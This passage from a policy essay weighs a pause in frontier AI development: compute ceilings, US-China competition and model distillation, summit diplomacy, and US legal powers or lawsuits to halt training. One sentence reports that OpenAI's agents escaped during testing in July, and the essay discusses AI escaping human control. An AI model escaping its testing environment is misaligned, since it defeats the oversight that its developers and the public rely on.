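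Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but he objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and he does not think the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's article adds that the cost of complying with new rules would fall hardest on young companies.

The strength of Bellamy's objection depends on the kind of freeze. If every developer had to stop where it was, his institute would stay six months behind for as long as the freeze lasted, and the leaders could keep selling the best models without fear of a challenger. If the rule set one ceiling for everybody, the leaders would stop there and the institute could catch up, perhaps six months later. Its smaller budget would matter less during that time because better methods would keep reducing the compute it needed. A shared ceiling would weaken the leaders'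 technical advantage, but not their hold on customers, data centres and capital.

A ceiling on compute would spare most small firms the cost of compliance. An exemption below 10²⁶ FLOP would cover any developer that could not run about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. But a limit as low as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would apply to many ordinary developers, and smaller firms would then have a much stronger complaint about compliance costs.

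The objection is also weaker because the leaders' share of the world's compute is already rising without a freeze, so a freeze would not be the main cause of their dominance. But a freeze could make that dominance more profitable, which is a good reason for a public body to set the ceiling and decide when to lift it.

### Can the United States slow down alone?

Many supporters of slowing down think China has to slow too. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies reason that if AI that can build its own successor is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, it is also powerful enough to give whoever builds it first a decisive lead. In their view, the United States could therefore risk slowing its own developers only if something held China back at the same time, and strict export controls make that possible.

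ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States has more room than this suggests, because Chinese developers depend on American progress. They distill American models, adopt methods that others have tested, and buy data and training tasks a few months later at a lower price. Without this help, the article estimates, Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. The larger figure comes from an estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. At 12-fold yearly growth, a 16-fold gap takes about 13 months to close.

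The dispute matters for a slowdown of the length Amodei has in mind. If American developers moved at half their normal speed, they would need two years to gain one extra year. Chinese developers who started seven months behind and kept their full speed would draw level after 14 months and be five months ahead after two years. But if Chinese developers need American models to stay that close, the slowdown would also delay the advances they can copy. They could then overtake only through their own research, which starts about 13.5 months behind. They would draw level after 27 months, so the United States would narrowly keep its lead through the two-year slowdown.

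The case for America slowing down alone depends heavily on how much of China's position comes from copying. Nobody can measure this well, and the estimates rely on a few distillation experiments and on the link between compute and capability. China's dependence on copying may also be weakening for other reasons. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences last, America would lose less of its lead by slowing down.

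Delaying releases would threaten the American lead less than slowing research would, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from each finished model. But ChinaTalk points out that delaying releases does not slow the growth of capabilities. It would reduce the danger of customers misusing a model, but not the danger of a model escaping during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

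Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed that the US and China negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can be sure that leading AI will not escape human control, NPR reports. She argues that Americans have more in common with people in China than with AI agents that might come to control everyone. A joint freeze would remove the problem of China catching up, but both sides would have to trust the checks. Amodei says any agreement with China "must either have ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that a breach would not threaten a country's military survival.

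### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. A channel for reporting incidents could help prevent a panic after an accident, but neither country gave up anything to create it.

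Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that competition between the countries would not affect this. The agreement was probably possible because a rule about who authorises an attack leaves both sides free to build stronger models. In the same interview, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models.

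A day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China. But the day before, he had told other Pacific leaders that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

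Export controls and negotiation also interfere with each other. The US restricted China's access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably be "a pretty big red line for China". China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, metals that many advanced products need, and used it in October 2025 after an earlier American rule.

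Amodei wants both strict controls and an agreement on safety. The controls might give China a reason to bargain, since a country that is falling behind gains more from a mutual halt. But they might also convince Chinese leaders that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks safety talks have probably become less likely since the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips, because China sees a divided American government and doesn't know whom to talk to. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to settle a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

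### Who could order a halt?

If the companies do not agree to stop, the American government might order them to. No federal law was written for this purpose, so a president would have to interpret an older law broadly or ask Congress for a new one.

The Defense Production Act is the strongest candidate for a legal power to force a stop. It provides for voluntary agreements, and it also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. An order could require Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to reserve their chips for approved work, leaving none for a large training run. There is a rough precedent from 1942, when the government used a similar wartime power to close gold mines it considered inessential so that miners and equipment could go elsewhere. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners no compensation. But the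 closures took place during a world war, and their aim was to free resources for other uses. The 2023 executive order on AI used the Act only to require reports. The allocation power also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

Two emergency laws have a narrower reach. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. He could use it to cut off a Chinese customer much more easily than to cut off OpenAI. The Communications Act of 1934 lets him close facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war. No president has used it against a data centre, and a court might decide that an AI data centre is not a facility for wire communication.

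Courts have stopped presidents who went beyond what Congress allowed. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them within two months. A compute provider with billions of dollars at stake would surely bring a similar challenge, and a judge could suspend the order during the case. Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by passing a law that sets a limit on training and requires compute providers to enforce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

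An order would cover only what is under American jurisdiction. It could apply to an American company's data centres abroad by binding the company, although the host country might object. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country. If he carried that out, more of the world's compute would be within reach of American courts and inspectors.

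On 12 November four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide reports that the groups accuse the companies of breaching the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's property, including computer systems. The suit targets developers and does not name Microsoft, Oracle or Amazon as defendants, so the court would not order those three to switch anything off.

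The groups are asking for far more than courts usually grant under that law, and any order would face years of appeals. But if a judge ordered all five developers to stop, they could obey without making an agreement with each other, and the subscribers suing over the September statements would have no new agreement to challenge.
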